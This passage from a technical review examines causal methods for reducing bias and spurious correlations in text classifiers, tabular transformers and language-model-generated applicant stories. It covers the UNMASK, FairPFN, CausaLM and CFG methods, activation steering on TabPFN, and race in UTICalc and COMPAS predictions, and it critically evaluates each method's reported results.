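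### Combining intervention in training with subtraction

Another approach is to change what the network learns and then subtract whatever bias is left. *Debiasing NLU models via causal intervention and counterfactual reasoning* (Tian, Cao and colleagues, 2022) applies this to natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Models can often guess the answer from accidental patterns in how people wrote the examples. For instance, writers who needed a contradiction tended to add "not" or "never".

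Tian and colleagues assume that an unobserved confounder affects both the sentences and their labels, and they use backdoor adjustment to control for it during training. At prediction time, they treat the remaining bias as a direct effect and keep only the indirect effect. Using both operations makes sense in principle because they address different paths. The adjustment needs a stand-in for the unobserved confounder, which raises the same difficulties as the stored vectors in vision models. Tian and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on test sets designed to expose these shortcuts, with no loss on ordinary test data. Those tests concern robustness and include no sensitive attribute.

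*Mitigating Spurious Correlation in Natural Language Understanding with Counterfactual Inference* (2022) finds that subtraction works better when the model, rather than the telltale patterns in the text, is treated as the cause whose effect is removed. *Interventional Training for Out-Of-Distribution Natural Language Understanding* (2022) argues that existing interventions handle a single known confounder, while language tasks often have several unknown ones.

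### Setting a word's effect to an estimated value

CCDF divides a word's influence into a part to keep and a part to subtract. In *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers*, Bansal and Sharma (2023) instead estimate how much a word should affect the prediction and train the classifier to give it that much weight. For example, a film review that contains "8/10" is usually positive, and the rating helps when the rest is ambiguous. An ordinary classifier may give the rating too much weight, but removing all of its influence would discard useful information.

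Let T be 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent, let X be the rest of the text, and let Y be the label. The writer's intention C affects both T and X, and annotators choose Y after reading the text. The word's effect on the label is

τ = E_X[E(Y | X, T = 1) − E(Y | X, T = 0)]

This is a true backdoor adjustment because the analyst can observe X, and averaging over X blocks the path T ← C → X → Y.

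The difficulty is estimating τ when a word seldom appears in certain kinds of text. One option is to train a classifier g and compare its outputs with and without the word, but g will have learned the very correlation in question. Bansal and Sharma add a correction based on the classifier's errors:

τ̂ = (1/n) Σ [g(X_i, 1) − g(X_i, 0)] + (1/n) Σ α(Z_i)(Y_i − g(Z_i))

Here Z_i is the whole text. The usual weight α for a text containing the word is one divided by the probability of finding the word in such a text. If that probability is 1 in 200, the weight is 200, and a single odd label can distort the whole estimate. Bansal and Sharma therefore train a network to produce the weights directly, by minimising

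E[α(Z)² − 2(α(X, 1) − α(X, 0))]

For the word "kill", the learned weights were about 1.7 for comments full of other violent language and about 6.1 for comments in which the word was less expected, so the estimate relies most on comments where "kill" appears without the words that usually accompany it.

The researchers tested the estimator on data in which they had set the true effect. When that effect was 50 percentage points and one text in twenty broke the correlation, the average errors with BERT were 17.4 points for the simple comparison, 31.4 for the usual weights and 1.5 for the learned weights. The learned weights were less reliable, with an error of 15.6 points, when the model was the smaller DistilBERT and only one text in a hundred broke the correlation.

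Training can enforce the estimate by adding a penalty to the ordinary loss J:

J + λ(f(X, 1) − f(X, 0) − τ)²

With τ = 0, this penalises any response to the word, much like logit pairing. For their main results, Bansal and Sharma used an easier-to-train version, which adds copies of the texts with the word inserted or removed and gives a copy a different label more often when the estimated effect is larger.

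One test used online comments and the word "kill". To strengthen the correlation between "kill" and toxicity, the researchers discarded 95% of the comments that contained the word but that a preliminary classifier otherwise rated harmless. The last column averages the accuracies on four groups: toxic and harmless comments, with and without the word. All figures are percentages for BERT.

| Training | Accuracy, harmless comments with "kill" | Accuracy, all comments | Average of the four groups |
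|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.80 | 79.38 | 65.24 |
| Word deleted | 15.22 | 78.40 | 66.02 |
| Effect set to zero | 11.59 | 78.87 | 65.88 |
| Effect set to the estimate | 10.14 | 79.66 | 66.25 |
| Subsampling | 28.26 | 77.25 | 67.52 |

Using the estimated effect gave the best overall accuracy, but only 0.3 points above ordinary training. It did little for the comments that the correlation harms, since the classifier still misclassified 90% of the harmless comments containing "kill". Subsampling helped those comments far more but lowered overall accuracy by about two points.

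On film reviews with ratings, using the estimated effect had no clear advantage over setting the effect to zero. Overall accuracy was 89.38% with the estimate and 89.33% with zero, while average accuracy over the four groups was 63.36% with the estimate and 68.00% with zero.

A larger problem for fairness is that τ measures the word's effect on the annotators' labels. In the same collection of comments, Bansal and Sharma estimated that "gay" raises the probability of a toxic label by 22.3 percentage points and "black" by 12.9, compared with 14.6 for "racist" and 0.1 for "guys". They interpret the figures for "gay" and "black" as signs of annotator bias. If the estimates are right, a classifier trained to match them would reproduce that bias. Bansal and Sharma suggest setting τ to zero in such cases, which makes the target a moral decision instead of an estimate.

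### Finding the patterns without a word list

CCDF needs a list of trigger words, and even estimating a word's effect requires someone to suspect that word first. Zhou and Zhu (2024), in *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective*, avoid word lists by working on the features in a network's last layer. They switch off one feature at a time to see how the prediction changes, then retrain the layer to favour the features they judge to be causal. This method doesn't require anyone to name the biased words, but it also doesn't reveal which words were involved.

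*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, August 2026) is a four-step system that uses language models to produce patterns people can read.

1. GPT-4o reads batches of training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text, such as a check for any word from a set of religious terms.
2. The system removes duplicates, repairs faulty code and keeps patterns that are associated with a label in one part of the data and again in another.
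3. GPT-4o rewrites texts so that the pattern disappears but the correct label stays the same. Another model, Qwen3-32B, checks the label. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls by more than three percentage points on average, and the fall is statistically significant, the pattern counts as one the classifier relies on.
4. The same code sorts the training texts into groups by pattern and label. Retraining the last layer on equal numbers from each group then weakens the association.

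The third step tests whether the classifier relies on a correlation found in the data. On natural language inference, BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns that remained after the second step, and RoBERTa relied on six. The test did not show that either model relied on the pattern with the strongest association, "always" or "every" in one sentence and "never" or "no" in the other, but with only 27 rewritten pairs it could have missed a modest effect.

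On a large set of online comments, UNMASK reduced 1,695 proposals to ten patterns. Six of them contained identity terms, covering six of the eight identities that human annotators had marked, all except "male" and "female". The other patterns included insults, interjections and frequent use of "you". Rewriting comments to remove sexual orientation terms lowered BERT's predicted probability of toxicity by 49 points on average, and removing insults lowered it by 67.

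These figures overstate the effect of each pattern alone. When a comment matched several patterns, GPT-4o tried to remove them together, so part of the 49 points may come from an insult in the same comment. Nine of the ten patterns still passed for BERT under a stricter test that removed one pattern and kept the others. In a human check of 100 accepted rewrites, 94 had kept the correct label.

Ravuru and Srivastava measured accuracy for each combination of the eight identities and two labels. For BERT, retraining raised accuracy on the worst combination from 58.97% to 71.84% and lowered average accuracy from 92.59% to 90.99%. Earlier work with human-labelled groups had reached 70.1% on the worst combination. Using a list of the ten single words most associated with a label gave 64.80%. That list contained only insults and no identity terms, so a list based on correlation can overlook the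 groups at risk.

The causal check added less to this result than the search for patterns did. Using all ten patterns gave 70.67%, 1.2 points below the score with just the nine that passed the stricter test. That difference is smaller than the roughly 1.9-point variation between runs.

Another debiasing method trains the classifier alongside a model that sees only the patterns. With this method, worst-case accuracy was 65.96% using UNMASK's patterns and 69.34% using the list of insults. For all eight identities, the classifier was more accurate on harmless comments and less accurate on toxic ones. CCDF showed the same trade-off on texts with non-offensive identity terms.

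The check also cannot show whether a classifier is wrong to rely on a pattern, so someone still has to judge which patterns are unfair. On film reviews, it found no reliance on words such as "terrible" and "excellent", and Ravuru and Srivastava explain that these words express the sentiment the classifier should detect. But if a rewrite removes "terrible" and keeps the review negative, it has to leave or add other negative wording, so an unchanged prediction may mean only that the classifier detects both. Insults signal toxicity in roughly the way "terrible" signals a bad review, yet the check did find reliance on insults.

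UNMASK also requires every pattern to be a rule that code can test on the text, so Ravuru and Srivastava list topic and style among the biases it cannot find. It could detect a few spellings typical of African American English, but it would probably miss a classifier's response to the dialect as a whole.

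## Race in clinical and criminal-justice predictions: changing a transformer's activations

CORSAIR and CCDF correct a classifier's output. Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026) intervene earlier, on a transformer's activations, which are the numbers each layer passes to the next. Their paper, *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, uses this method to reduce the effect of race on predictions about sick children and criminal defendants.

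Their model is TabPFN, a transformer for tables. A transformer is a neural network in which each layer adds its output to a running total. TabPFN's developers trained it on a huge number of synthetic datasets generated from random structural equations. Given labelled and unlabelled rows from a new problem, it predicts the missing labels without further training. This causal pretraining does not make the predictions fair. Liu and Khalil (2026), in *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens*, found that TabPFN was more accurate than the models they compared it with, but that its fairness gains were moderate and inconsistent.

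### Race in the infection calculator

UTICalc estimates the probability that a child under two with a fever has a urinary tract infection. Children this young can't give a urine sample on demand, so getting one quickly requires a catheter, which is uncomfortable. The tool's cutoff for recommending a catheter is 2%.

The first version, from 2018, used race (Black or not) as a predictor. American paediatric guidelines from 2011 had also counted being White as a risk factor for girls, and not being Black as one for boys. *Disparities in Urine Testing Among Febrile Children in US Emergency Departments* objects that using race this way implies a physical difference between groups, and that there is no evidence of one. In 2022 the developers replaced race with two predictors, earlier infections and the duration of the fever. The tool still detected about 96% of infections.

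Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) compared the two versions in *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*. The new one had a significantly smaller gap in true positive rates between Black children and others. It added a catheter recommendation for 27 of 112 Black children and withdrew one for 35 of 180 others. However, the difference between the groups' expected outcome values, which the researchers based on treatment costs, did not change significantly.

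For the steering experiment, Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran added race back to the six predictors of the 2022 version. Their other dataset is COMPAS, which covers 6,172 defendants from Broward County, Florida. The task is to use race (African-American or other), sex, age and three variables that count earlier offences to predict who will reoffend within two years.

Without any correction, TabPFN was 75.5% accurate on the infection data and 74.8% on COMPAS, with equalized-odds gaps of 0.171 and 0.315. These figures are probably too high because they come from the training data, for which TabPFN had been given the labels. Grari and colleagues' ordinary classifier was 67% accurate on COMPAS. The paper gives the size of the infection dataset as 1,686 children in one place and 1,171 in another.

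### Two ways to make a counterfactual record

The method first pairs each record x with a counterfactual record x′. The simplest way to create x′ is to flip the race field and leave everything else unchanged. For a defendant, this keeps the number of earlier offences the same, even though uneven policing may have contributed to it.

The alternative is to ask a language model which other fields would change. Anderson and colleagues used a small version of Llama 3, run on their own computer to keep the health records private. They gave the model the record and the permitted values for each field, and asked what the record would look like if the person's race had been different. They told it to change only fields that race could plausibly affect, and to avoid stereotypes. Because they supplied no causal rules, the answer depends on what the model has learned about the world.

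They then dropped every generated record that contradicted at least one arrow in the causal graph for its dataset, which they estimated from the data with an algorithm called LiNGAM. That removed 32% of the infection records, leaving 271 of 398, and 23% of the COMPAS records, leaving 2,853 of 3,696.

Passing this check is weak evidence that a record is right. LiNGAM assumes linear relationships and no hidden confounders, and a linear equation with added noise describes the infection data poorly because every predictor has only two values. Anderson and colleagues call the check a practical proxy. The filter may also distort the sample. A record with many changed fields has more chances to contradict an arrow in the causal graph, so the records that pass are probably closer to a plain flip than the language model's average answer.

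The prompt's request for "minimal, realistic, actionable feature changes" has a similar effect. Such changes would suit a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to do differently, but counterfactual fairness requires every change that a different race would have brought about, however large. Even a perfect prompt would produce only a plausible guess, because data can't determine what would have happened to an individual.

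For COMPAS, it isn't clear which fields should change in a counterfactual record. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) allows the number of earlier offences to be either a confounder or a mediator. The record should keep the original number if it is a confounder, but may need a new one if it is a mediator.

### Finding the layer and splitting the effect

The second step looks for the layer that carries the effect of race. Anderson and colleagues measure the counterfactual gap over all the pairs. They then switch off one layer at a time, by setting its output weights to zero, and calculate how much of the gap disappears:

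r = 1 − (gap without the layer) / (gap with all layers)

TabPFN has twelve layers, numbered 0 to 11. Layer 10 had the highest r, at 1.6%, followed by layer 9 at 1.3%. No other layer exceeded 0.4%, and the twelve values sum to between 4% and 6%. A low r doesn't prove that a layer is unimportant, since other layers may compensate when it is missing, but 1.6% is a weak basis for intervening at layer 10.

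The third step uses activation patching, which runs the network on one record but replaces a layer's activation with the one from another record. Let a(x) be the activation of layer 10 for record x, and let ← mean "replaced by".

Total effect: P(Ŷ | x′) − P(Ŷ | x)

Direct effect: P(Ŷ | x′, a ← a(x)) − P(Ŷ | x)

Indirect effect: P(Ŷ | x, a ← a(x′)) − P(Ŷ | x)

Suppose a model predicts a 0.30 probability that a defendant will reoffend, and 0.20 when given the counterfactual record. The total effect is −0.10. If the counterfactual record with the original activation gives 0.24, the direct effect is −0.06. If the original record with the counterfactual activation gives 0.27, the indirect effect is −0.03. Under Pearl's definition of the indirect effect, these two effects don't have to add up to the total, because networks contain interactions.

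Patching intervenes on the network, so it can show that an activation influences the output. FairSteer, an earlier method for language models, trains a classifier to detect biased activations and uses the average difference between biased and unbiased activations as its steering vector. Anderson and colleagues point out that this identifies only a correlation.

The mediator in these formulas is layer 10, so "direct" means bypassing that layer, not bypassing other fields such as earlier offences. Anderson and colleagues blur this distinction when they conclude that their method reduced the direct effect of race more than the effects of correlated features. Flipping race in a record changes no other field, so none of the effect can pass through correlated features.

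### Adding a steering vector

The fourth step changes the activations at prediction time, without retraining. The steering vector v is the difference between the activations for the original and counterfactual records, and α sets its strength:

v = a(x) − a(x′)

a ← a + αv

Anderson and colleagues say they first scale v to length one, but their update formula adds the unscaled vector. It is therefore unclear how large a change their chosen strength, α = 75, represents.

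They derived four vectors, one for each combination of dataset and kind of counterfactual record, and tested all four on both datasets. The table shows the changes in total effect (in units of probability) and accuracy (in percentage points).

| Source of the vector | Total effect, infections | Accuracy, infections | Total effect, COMPAS | Accuracy, COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infection data, race flipped | −0.154 | −5.5 | −0.089 | −4.3 |
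| COMPAS, race flipped | −0.125 | −1.0 | +0.165 | −2.5 |
| Infection data, generated records | −0.021 | 0 | −0.018 | −2.0 |
| COMPAS, generated records | −0.088 | 0 | −0.046 | −0.6 |

The total effect fell significantly in seven of the eight settings. The exception was the vector from flipped COMPAS records, which increased the effect of race on COMPAS itself, although it had reduced the effect modestly at strengths up to about 40. Anderson and colleagues suspect the failure is related to fields that are highly correlated with race but stayed the same in the flipped records.

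Vectors from generated records reduced the effect by 0.018 to 0.088 and lowered accuracy by 0 to 2 points. The flip-based vectors mostly produced larger reductions in both. The two kinds are hard to compare, though, because Anderson and colleagues apparently tested them on different sets of pairs. Some of the accuracy losses are also uncertain. The 2.5-point loss is not statistically significant, but its confidence interval runs from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 6.

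### Other explanations for the fall

A smaller total effect doesn't necessarily mean that the network has less information about race. If the steered network adds the same vector to a record and its counterfactual, the difference between their activations stays exactly the same:

(a(x) + αv) − (a(x′) + αv) = a(x) − a(x′)

Any reduction must then come from how the rest of the network responds to the shifted activations. Steering may push the probabilities towards 0 or 1, where the same difference in log-odds makes a smaller difference in probability. Suppose the log-odds for the two records are 0 and 1, which gives probabilities of 0.50 and 0.73. Adding 2 to both log-odds gives probabilities of 0.88 and 0.95. The gap falls from 0.23 to 0.07, although race still shifts the log-odds by 1. Comparing log-odds before and after steering would test this explanation, as would steering with a random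 vector of the same length, but the paper reports neither.

The split into direct and indirect effects also raises doubts about whether the vector removed race from layer 10. Steering that layer mainly reduced the direct effect, which bypasses it, while the indirect effect stayed the same or rose slightly in several settings. If the vector had removed race from the layer, one would expect mainly the indirect effect to fall.

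Anderson and colleagues take the fact that vectors work across datasets as a sign that TabPFN has a representation of race that both tasks share. But TabPFN receives values without column names, so race is to it a column with two values like any other. A vector that compresses the probabilities in general would also work on both datasets. That would help explain why the vector from generated COMPAS records reduced the effect on the infection data four times as much as the infection data's own vector did.

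Accuracy is a poor measure of how much steering harms the infection calculator's predictions. It is calculated at a 50% cutoff, but doctors use a cutoff of 2%. Unchanged accuracy means only that steering moved no predictions across the 50% line, or that the changes cancelled out. A shift of two percentage points would hardly affect accuracy but could change many catheter recommendations. Equalized-odds gaps are reported only for the uncorrected model, so it's also unknown whether steering made error rates more equal.

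The obvious alternative to steering is to delete the race column. If the paired records differ only in that column, deleting it would reduce the total effect to exactly zero. UTICalc's developers removed race in 2022 with almost no loss of sensitivity. The experiment doesn't compare steering with deletion. Steering would be more useful where race also acts through other fields, but in those cases it depends on the generated records.

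### FairPFN: removing the effect in pretraining

Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues (2025), in *FairPFN*, change how a transformer like TabPFN learns in the first place. They repeat the following steps for about 1.5 million synthetic causal models:

1. Generate random structural equations in which a binary sensitive attribute A has no causes.
2. Use them to produce a table with features and an outcome, both of which A may influence.
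3. Remove the arrows out of A and recompute the outcome for the same rows. This gives the fair outcome.
4. Train the transformer to predict the fair outcome from the original table.

For a new table, the user only has to say which column is the sensitive attribute. Robertson and colleagues describe the result as an average over possible causal models φ:

p(y_fair | x, D) ∝ ∫ p(y_fair | x, φ) p(D | φ) p(φ) dφ

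Here D is the labelled table. Causal models that fit the table better get more weight from the likelihood p(D | φ), so researchers don't have to choose a single graph. But several models may fit equally well and still imply different counterfactuals. Their relative weights then depend only on the prior p(φ), which reflects how often the researchers generated each kind of model in pretraining.

The FairPFN paper tests its model on the law school and Adult datasets, with race as the protected attribute. Changing race shifted the average prediction by less than 0.01 on both, and accuracy was close to that of an unconstrained model. On the law school data, no individual's prediction changed by more than 0.05. On Adult, the average change was 0.01, but the paper gives the maximum as 0.2 in one place and 0.75 in another, so race may still greatly affect the predictions for a few people.

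The counterfactuals in these tests came from causal models that Robertson and colleagues fitted using assumed graphs. FairPFN had no access to those graphs, which makes this a harder test than Fair K's, where the same model produced both the predictor and the counterfactuals.

FairPFN has no formal guarantee for a particular dataset. When the sensitive attribute itself had causes, FairPFN behaved like an ordinary classifier. It doesn't correct for other sensitive attributes, and on the law school data, removing the effect of race made the predictions more strongly correlated with sex. With fewer than 250 rows, it sometimes left an effect of up to 0.2 in either direction. It is designed to remove the whole effect of race, so an analyst can't use it to keep some causal paths and remove others.

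### Penalising attention to a sensitive field

Instead of learning fairness from synthetic examples, a transformer can have a penalty for unfairness in its training loss. Dong and Quan (2026), in *Efficient and Interpretable Transformer for Counterfactual Fairness*, apply one to attention, the part of a transformer that sets how much weight each field gets when the network combines them. Their loss is

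L = L_pred + λ (1/C) Σ_i ‖A_s(x) − A_s(x with s = s_i)‖²

L_pred is the ordinary prediction loss, s is the sensitive field, C is the number of values s can take, and A_s is the list of attention weights that every field, including s itself, gives to s. The penalty is zero if these weights are the same for every value of s.

Equal attention alone would not stop a standard transformer from using the field s, because the field's content also reaches the output by other routes. Dong and Quan therefore built a simpler network that represents each field by a single number and removed the connection that lets information skip the attention step. In this network, the attention s gets either always rises or always falls as its number increases. Two values of s therefore get the same attention only if they have the same number, in which case the rest of the network processes them identically.

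They tested it on a million synthetic bank account applications, about 1.1% of them fraudulent, with the customer's age as the sensitive attribute. Their counterfactual measure, which compares the distributions of predictions after changing age, fell from 0.073 to zero, while the area under the ROC curve fell from 0.8925 to 0.8910. The same penalty in a standard tabular transformer reduced the measure only from 0.080 to 0.065. On 235,636 business insurance policies, with credit score as the sensitive attribute, the simpler network's gap in predicted claims fell from 92.76 to zero, and RMSE rose by 0.1%.

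The zero is less impressive than it looks, because the test changes only the sensitive field. A classifier whose output never changes with age depends only on the other fields, as does a classifier trained without age. Dong and Quan trained one without age. Its area under the ROC curve was lower than with the penalty, at 0.8826, but its area under the precision-recall curve was slightly higher, at 0.1478 compared with 0.1453. On the training data, the equalized-odds gap was much smaller with the penalty (0.23) than with deletion (0.65), but on the test data the gap with the penalty was 0.71.

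The method thus nearly guarantees that the sensitive field has no direct effect, but it does not specifically address fields that age or credit score may have influenced. Dong and Quan say it offers no formal causal guarantee.

### CausaLM: making BERT forget a concept

A table has a column for race, but in text the information may be spread over names, pronouns and many other words. Feder, Oved and colleagues (2020), in *CausaLM*, remove such a concept from BERT's representation of the text before training a classifier on it. They continue BERT's pretraining with two extra tasks:

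L = L_BERT + L_control − λ L_concept

L_concept is the loss of a small classifier that predicts the unwanted concept, such as race, from the representation. Because of the minus sign, training changes BERT to make this classifier fail. The classifier's role is similar to that of the adversary Grari and colleagues used. L_control is the loss for a related concept that BERT should retain, such as gender. The user needs a causal graph to decide which concepts to protect, and the estimate may be wrong if the graph omits one.

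The difference between a classifier's predictions with the ordinary and altered representations estimates the concept's effect. To check this estimate, Feder and colleagues wrote templates that produced 33,738 sentences about people's moods, so they could measure the true effect by switching names and pronouns. The table gives each effect as the sum of the absolute changes in probability over the possible moods. INLP, another removal method, does not protect related concepts.

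| Concept | Correlation with the mood label | True effect | CausaLM | INLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Almost none | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Gender | Strongest tested | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.437 |
| Race | Almost none | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.591 |
| Race | Strongest tested | 0.345 | 0.332 | 0.650 |

CausaLM's estimates were all within 0.04 of the true value, but an error of that size can be large relative to a small effect. Where race was almost uncorrelated with mood, the estimate was three times the true value. INLP's errors were much larger, which suggests that protecting related concepts matters, although the two methods also remove information in different ways.

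Classifiers using the altered representation were also more accurate when they were trained on the most strongly correlated data and tested on uncorrelated data. Removing race raised accuracy from 92.2% to 97.0%, and removing gender raised it from 92.4% to 97.1%. As with backdoor adjustment, this kind of test favours a method that discards the clue. Accuracy also doesn't measure how much switching a name would still change the new classifier's predictions.

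Feder and colleagues tested whether BERT had forgotten the concept. A classifier trained to recover gender from the altered representation did only slightly better than chance, while race was somewhat easier to recover. They regard this as a sanity check, because information that one classifier fails to extract may still be there. CausaLM also cannot change a concept's value, only delete it. It therefore compares a sentence about a woman with a version that has no gender, although English sentences about a person usually indicate the person's gender.

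Feder and colleagues changed the representation because they thought the technology of the time could not feasibly generate realistic counterfactual texts. Later methods use such texts. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) trains a second model on approximate counterfactual texts to imitate how the original would respond to them. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) treats a language model as a set of structural equations to generate the text that the same model would have produced after an intervention on its internals.

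## Applicant profiles written by language models: removing chosen causal paths

FairPFN removes the whole effect of a sensitive attribute, even where part of that effect seems justified. *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko, 2026) lets the user keep some causal paths and remove others. Its method, CFG, does this for stories that a language model writes, so it must handle several related attributes at once.

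In the main example, an analyst needs invented applicants to test an employment-support service and asks a language model for a story about a 40-year-old woman, including her education, employment status and annual salary. To keep stereotypes out of the stories, the analyst wants sex to have no direct effect on employment or salary, but accepts differences that arise through education. Employment complicates the task because it is both a requested attribute and a cause of salary.

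### Splitting a group gap into three parts

CFG relies on a graph called the standard fairness model, which has four kinds of variable:

- A is the sensitive attribute, here sex.
- Z stands for background variables such as age. A does not affect them, but A and Z may have common causes.
- M stands for mediators, such as education.
- Y is the outcome, such as salary.

A and Z have arrows to M, and all three have arrows to Y. The graph has no other hidden common causes. The difference between two groups' average outcomes then splits into a direct effect, an indirect effect through M, and a spurious effect from the association between A and Z.

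Suppose that salary, in thousands of dollars, averages

20 − 4A + 20D + 0.5 × age

where A is 1 for women and 0 for men, and D is 1 for people with a degree. The men in the sample are 44 years old on average and the women 40. Half of the men have a degree, but only 40% of them would have one if they had been women. Age doesn't affect who gets a degree, so 40% of the actual women have one too.

| | Average salary | Change |
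|---|---|---|
| Men | 52 | |
| The same men, paid as women | 48 | −4 (direct) |
| The same men, also with the education they would have had as women | 46 | −2 (indirect) |
| Women | 44 | −2 (spurious) |

The last step has nothing to do with how sex affects anyone. It replaces people who are 44 on average with people who are 40. The direct and indirect effects have the same formulas as in the earlier hiring example, but averaged over actual men only. The spurious effect is

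E[Y | A = 1] − E[Y with A = 1 and M = M₁ | A = 0]

where M₁ stands for the mediators a person would have as a woman, and the condition A = 0 restricts the second average to actual men. The three parts add up to the whole gap. When a story contains several attributes, CFG splits the gap for each one separately and treats all the earlier attributes as mediators.

### Keeping the path through education

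Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 restricts employment practices that produce large disparities between groups. An employer may still be able to use a factor that correlates with sex or race if it is relevant to the job, an exception called business necessity. According to *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, some rulings of the European Court of Justice have accepted evidence of lost accuracy as part of such a justification.

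The analyst lists the exempt variables, and CFG keeps every path that contains at least one of them. Four paths lead from sex to salary in the applicant example.

| Path | Education exempt | Employment exempt |
|---|---|---|
| sex → salary | removed | removed |
| sex → education → salary | kept | removed |
| sex → employment → salary | removed | kept |
| sex → education → employment → salary | kept | kept |

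If education is exempt, CFG can draw a 40-year-old woman's education from the distribution for women of that age. It then draws her employment from the distribution for 40-year-old men with the same education, and her salary from the distribution for men of the same age, education and employment. In the numerical example, removing the direct and spurious effects but exempting education would leave a gap of $2,000.

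The data do not support every such choice. They do if, whenever a variable is exempt, every direct cause of it that sex affects is also exempt. Exempting only education meets this condition, because its only cause in the graph besides sex is age, which sex does not affect. Exempting only employment does not, because sex affects education and education affects employment. Keeping the last path in the table while removing sex → education → salary would require both the education a person has as a woman and the education the same person would have had as a man, and no dataset contains both. CFG can still be used by assuming that people keep their rank when their circumstances change, which is the assumption ρ = 1 from the law school case.

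Zheng and colleagues use nearly the same rule in CausalPre, which edits a dataset until every path from the sensitive attribute to the label passes through an admissible attribute. CausalPre infers the relationships it needs from the data, without a causal graph, but someone still has to decide which attributes are admissible.

### From query to story

CFG works in five steps.

1. Analyse the query. A classifier checks whether the request raises a fairness concern. A language model then lists the attributes in it and separates those the user has supplied from those the story should add.
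2. Fit a population model. CFG uses survey data to estimate how the requested attributes are distributed given the supplied ones. The preferred estimator, a type of random forest, can sample whole records, which preserves the relationships between attributes.
3. Obtain a causal graph, either from a collection of existing graphs or by asking a language model to propose one.
4. Remove the chosen effects. The user selects direct, indirect or spurious effects and any exempt variables. CFG then adjusts the population records one attribute at a time, in causal order. For example, a woman whose salary is at the 70th percentile for comparable women gets the 70th percentile for comparable men.
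5. Write the story. CFG samples a record from the adjusted population and puts its values in the prompt as fixed requirements. If the story gets any of them wrong, CFG prompts the model again.

The language model receives the applicant's salary as an input, such as "less than $25,000", and has to include it in the story it writes.

### The guarantee for full removal

Okanović and colleagues prove a theorem for the case in which CFG removes every effect of A on the generated attributes. It computes each attribute as if everyone belonged to a reference group a₀:

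Yᵢ\* = fᵢ(a₀, Z, Y₁\*, …, Yᵢ₋₁\*, Uᵢ)

Let y be the full list of generated attributes and P\* the adjusted distribution. Then, for every a, z and y,

P\*(y | a, z) = P(y | a₀, z)

P\*(a | z, y) = P(a | z)

The first equation means that education, employment and salary have the same distribution for women and men of the same age. The second applies when the analyst gives the other attributes and asks for the person's sex. For a 40-year-old graduate who works full-time and earns $52,000, the answer depends only on the age.

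The second equation follows from the first. The adjusted distribution of complete records is P(a, z) P(y | a₀, z). The second factor is the same for women and men, so it cancels when you calculate the probability of each sex given z and y.

Equal treatment holds only among people with the same background. If an analyst requests stories about 25-year-old women and 50-year-old men, the two groups' salaries will still differ. The theorem also assumes that the graph is correct and that CFG estimates the distributions without error.

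The equations do not determine which group should be the reference. Okanović and colleagues use men and White people as the reference groups, so full removal gives women the outcomes of men. Using women as the reference would also satisfy the equations but would produce a different salary distribution.

Requests that supply some of the outcomes are harder. Suppose the analyst gives an applicant's sex, age and education and asks only for employment and salary. If the education comes from a real record, sex may already have affected it. To produce a fully adjusted record, CFG would have to replace the supplied education.

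### Tests on three surveys and a synthetic population

Okanović and colleagues used 8,192 records from each of three US surveys. They compared Black or Hispanic people with White people in a survey of drug use and a survey of health, and women with men in the American Community Survey. They also used a synthetic population for which they knew the true effects of sex. The outcomes included low income, marijuana use, obesity, diabetes and salary.

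Four open-weight models with 4 to 31 billion parameters wrote the stories. One of them, Qwen3.8-27B, then read every story and recorded the attributes, and the researchers estimated the effects from those records. The table shows average absolute effects in percentage points. An intermediate outcome, such as income, can affect a later one, such as marijuana use.

| Effect removed | Intermediate outcomes, population | Intermediate outcomes, stories | Final outcomes, population | Final outcomes, stories |
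|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 5.59 | 0.75 | 6.82 | 1.32 |
| Indirect | 3.33 | 1.04 | 2.62 | 0.97 |
| Spurious | 0.76 | 0.09 | 2.98 | 0.08 |
| All three (whole gap) | 8.65 | 0.64 | 6.56 | 0.54 |

The selected effect was smaller in the stories than in the population in 169 of 176 comparisons. In the other seven, the population effect was at most 0.76 points. After full removal, the direct, indirect and spurious parts were all small, so the near-zero gaps do not come from large effects cancelling out.

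The starting figures describe the US population, so a fall from 8.65 to 0.64 points means that the stories contain much less disparity than that population does. The fall does not show how biased the models' stories would have been without CFG, or whether simply asking for unbiased stories would have worked as well.

A separate test compares CFG with ordinary prompting, but its aim was to reproduce the population's gaps. At intermediate outcomes, the gaps in CFG's stories differed from the true gaps by 0.4 to 0.6 points on average, compared with 6.4 to 12.0 points for ordinary prompts. Putting the correct probabilities in the prompt increased the error for three of the four models, from 12.0 to 41.8 points with Gemma 4-31B. Stating in the prompt that 60% of such people are women doesn't necessarily make a model write about women 60% of the time, which is a good reason to draw the values outside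 the model.

In these main tests, CFG generated every attribute, including sex or race. In the applicant example, the analyst supplies sex and age instead. Okanović and colleagues tested this arrangement only on the drug-use survey and the synthetic population, where the selected effects again fell towards zero.

Okanović and colleagues tested the education exemption on the synthetic population, in which the share of people earning less than $50,000 was 9.27 points higher for women. Removing every path except those through education left a gap of 4.15 points. However, it's hard to tell whether CFG removed the right paths. The path sex → employment → salary was not exempt, so removing indirect effects should have reduced the total indirect effect somewhat, but it rose slightly, from 6.96 to 7.26 points. They acknowledge that this total does not separate permitted effects from ones that CFG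 failed to remove.

### An adjusted table and an unchanged model

The attributes recorded from the stories matched the sampled values in 98.7% to almost 100% of cases, depending on the model. Most of what the tests measured was therefore already set in the population table before the language model wrote anything. This also explains why four quite different models gave such similar results.

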